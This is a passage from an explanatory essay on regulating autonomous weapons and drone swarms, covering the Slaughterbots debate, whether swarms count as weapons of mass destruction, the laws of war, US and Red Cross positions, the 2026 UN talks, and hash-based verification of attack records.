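- terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018. They called scalability "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" in a passage that the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces. They also pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American anti-personnel drone, was already in mass production.

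The reply has held up better on production, as governments have since bought small lethal drones by the million. But the Switchblade has a wingspan of 60 centimetres, and FPV drones are also much larger than the film's drones and less reliable. The film's $25 million would buy about 56,000 guided drones, roughly the number Ukraine's forces received each week in 2025. In an average week, those forces claimed about 16,000 successful strikes, including strikes by bomber drones.

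Each side was partly right about defences. Scharre wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the film's drones, and armies in Ukraine now hang netting over roads near the front. Russell knew of no effective countermeasure in 2017, and several now exist. But he also said that defensive drones would have to be in place almost everywhere an attack might come, which is still the difficulty with short-range interceptors.

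Scharre and Russell disagreed less about access than it appears. Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons from terrorists but accepted that nothing would stop them from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell wanted a treaty mainly to keep large quantities off the market. He compared it to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which chemical companies must check who is placing a large order. A treaty could prevent the sale of 10,000 drones even if it failed to stop someone from making ten at home. The comparison is weaker for parts, because a large order of motors or cameras looks the same whether the buyer makes weapons or farm drones. No known terrorist attack has come close to the one in the film.

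The war in Ukraine has complicated Russell's main argument, which was about scale. Nearly all of Ukraine's millions of FPV drones have had a pilot, so a state can evidently recruit pilots for far more drones than Russell supposed, though a small group cannot. Autonomy also removes only the pilots, not the launch crews. China's Atlas vehicle carries 48 drones, so launching 10,000 at once would take 209 vehicles. With a crew of two in each, that is 418 people, about 24 times fewer than the 10,000 pilots needed at one per drone, but far more than a handful. Russell's point about relative numbers is sound, but the reply's phrase "essentially unlimited numbers" overstates it.

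A human pilot does not guarantee restraint either. Russian drone pilots in Ukraine's Kherson region could see on video the civilians they attacked, and in May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that these attacks were crimes against humanity.

### Whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, argued in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a narrower class, "armed, fully autonomous drone swarms", should count as weapons of mass destruction. By his definition, the machines in such a swarm move and select targets by themselves and work together towards shared objectives, on land, at sea, in the air or in space.

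He gave two main reasons. First, a large enough swarm could kill more people than any threshold set for mass destruction. Second, such swarms cannot reliably tell civilian from military targets because their software is limited and the swarms are complex, according to START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a summary of a talk he gave. The summary compares the swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly small nuclear weapons.

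The first reason would also apply to rifles, since enough of them would pass any threshold. An autonomous swarm differs from rifles because it needs so few people, but Kallenborn's definition does not mention people. It requires the drones to collaborate, which matters much less for the death toll. Five hundred autonomous drones working independently could kill about as many people as 500 that divide up their targets, and a state could avoid the label by switching off the links between its drones.

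The second reason depends on how good the software is. Scharre had observed that the drones in "Slaughterbots" are quite discriminating, since they kill exactly the people on their list. But a user who chooses civilians as targets can still carry out a massacre with a weapon that never misidentifies anyone.

Other critics question whether the weapons exist. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that the Perdix drones and several British, Russian, Chinese and Turkish projects were not yet fully fledged swarms. The label "weapon of mass destruction" has also been criticized for making Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones before the 2003 invasion. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'* recounts this complaint but defends the term, because what it covers affects which weapons governments buy and when they use force.

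Altmann and Suter took up a practical part of Kallenborn's idea, a "swarm score" based on the number of drones and the type and size of their munitions. States could ban swarms above a certain score. Nobody has yet worked out how many small drones should count as much as one large one. The ban would limit the size of each swarm, but not how many swarms one person could command.

### What the laws of war already require

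No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is a 1977 treaty that most countries have joined but the United States has not. It requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that a target is not. They may not bombard several clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one. That seems to rule out treating a whole town as a single approved target, although a lawyer could argue that aiming 96 drones at 96 vehicles treats each vehicle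 separately.

None of these rules specifies how many weapons one person may launch. The closest thing to a limit is the word "feasible". An army with one reviewer for 96 targets might argue that it checked as many as it could. A critic would answer that it could have launched fewer drones or brought more reviewers. The rules were written for commanders who decide on attacks one at a time, and courts have had few chances to settle that argument.

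Investigators also check compliance only after an army has acted, which Altmann considered normal for this body of law. This approach works better for the bombing of a single hospital than for thousands of small strikes a day.

### The American directive

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Crowder). The January 2023 version keeps that standard, though the update ordered in June 2026 may change the wording.

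American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term. It does not require a person to approve each attack. An officer can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon. One such decision could cover 96 drones, and the directive sets no maximum number.

The department requires realistic testing, new tests after software changes, and approval by senior officials before many autonomous weapons are developed and again before they are fielded. These officials can examine the software, which no foreign inspector is likely to be allowed to do. But the department is checking itself. It can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, and outsiders see few of the results.

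### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only in places without civilians. States would also limit the area, duration and scale of their use, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

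The ban on targeting people would matter a great deal in Ukraine, where armies use drones to hunt small groups of soldiers. It would still allow a pilot to pick out a soldier and let the drone steer itself for the last kilometre, because a person has chosen the target. But it would forbid sending a drone to find soldiers by itself, which an army short of pilots would want to do.

The limit on "scale" that the Red Cross wants comes closest to a limit on weapons per person, since it is meant to allow human judgement about a specific attack. But the Red Cross gives no figure, and a simple cap on attacks per authorisation would be easy to avoid. If the cap were 20, a commander could approve 96 attacks by signing five authorisations in a row. To prevent this, the rule would need to limit how many attacks a person may authorise in a given time.

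An outsider could check some of these limits without knowing how the software works. If a commander had recorded the permitted area and time window before launch, investigators could compare them with where and when the strikes happened. A strike on a house 10 kilometres outside the area would break the rule, whether a person or the software chose the target.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. At the 2021 review conference, Japan, the United States and others blocked any step towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021).

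Support for a treaty then grew. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported, and 156 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution that autumn. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) described January talks on a revised draft. In September the expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

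The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to early on 21 November 2026. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

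Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Lex International, a foundation that favours a treaty, also lists India as one of the main opponents. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced several meetings to be cancelled.

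Opponents have generally argued that the existing laws of war are enough. In 2017, Russell heard Russia argue that a treaty might interfere with peaceful uses of AI. He dismissed this argument because the treaty against biological weapons has not stopped biological research. China took a middle position in 2018, calling for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them.

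Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a binding agreement, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Its position is notable because Ukrainian companies are trying to build drones that find their own targets. Stop Killer Robots had argued in August, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), that states should hurry because armies were already deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Such deployment may equally make the states that own these weapons less willing to give them up.

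In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. No single state can veto such a resolution, but it is not binding. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A separate treaty might still discourage sales and make these weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them in large numbers.

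The two-year mandate sets no limit on the number of weapons per person and lets the experts decide what the rules should contain. In 2017 Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even, and a ban by 2027 still looks unlikely.

### Checking what software decides

Any treaty that limits autonomy would be hard to verify, a problem Altmann described in 2005. The same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack without it, and an inspector cannot see the difference from outside. States would not let foreigners read their weapons' software, and even if they did, they could change it the day after an inspection. An update might enable a guidance module that now follows a target picked by a pilot to select targets itself.

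The table lists Altmann and Suter's five options from most to least preferred. Some avoid this problem more fully than others. The middle column covers what each option would do about one person with many weapons.

| Option | Limit on weapons per person | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons that attack without meaningful human control | Indirect, through the time that control takes | Secure records of each attack |
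| Ban swarms of autonomous armed machines | Indirect; other large groups stay legal | Secure records of each attack |
| Limit armed swarms by number, size, range and weapons | Per swarm, but one person could command several | Inspections and observation of exercises |
| Set a minimum size, such as 2 metres for armed aircraft | None | Measurement |
| Cap the number of small armed aircraft and missiles | None; only the total | Data exchanges and inspections |

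The options that are easiest to verify do the least to ensure human control. To verify the first two options, Altmann and Suter rely on a method that Mark Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013. During each attack, the army records the sensor data, the messages and everything the operator does. A computer turns this record into a hash code, a short string of characters that would be completely different if anyone altered the record. The army keeps the record secret and sends only the code to an international organisation. If somebody later questions an attack, the organisation asks for the record, recalculates the code and checks that it matches the one the army sent.

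At 32 bytes each, the codes for ten million attacks a year would take up only 320 megabytes. Inspectors would need to read few records. If an army left people out of 1 percent of its recorded attacks, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such case 95 percent of the time. Ukrainian units already submit video of their strikes to earn points, so keeping records on this scale is realistic.

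A matching code proves only that nobody has changed the record since the army sent the code. The army could have faked an operator's approval from the start, or kept no record of some attacks. Wreckage without a matching record would be suspicious, but when both sides build drones from the same Chinese parts, investigators may struggle to prove which side's drone it came from. If jamming cuts the drone's link to the ground, the record kept there stops just as the drone begins to act alone.

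Accurate records would, however, show how much time each person had to check each target. Inspectors could call three seconds per target a violation only if the treaty set a minimum time for each check or a maximum number of attacks one person may approve in an hour. If each check took 30 seconds and the reviewer was busy no more than 70 percent of the time, the maximum would be 84 attacks an hour.
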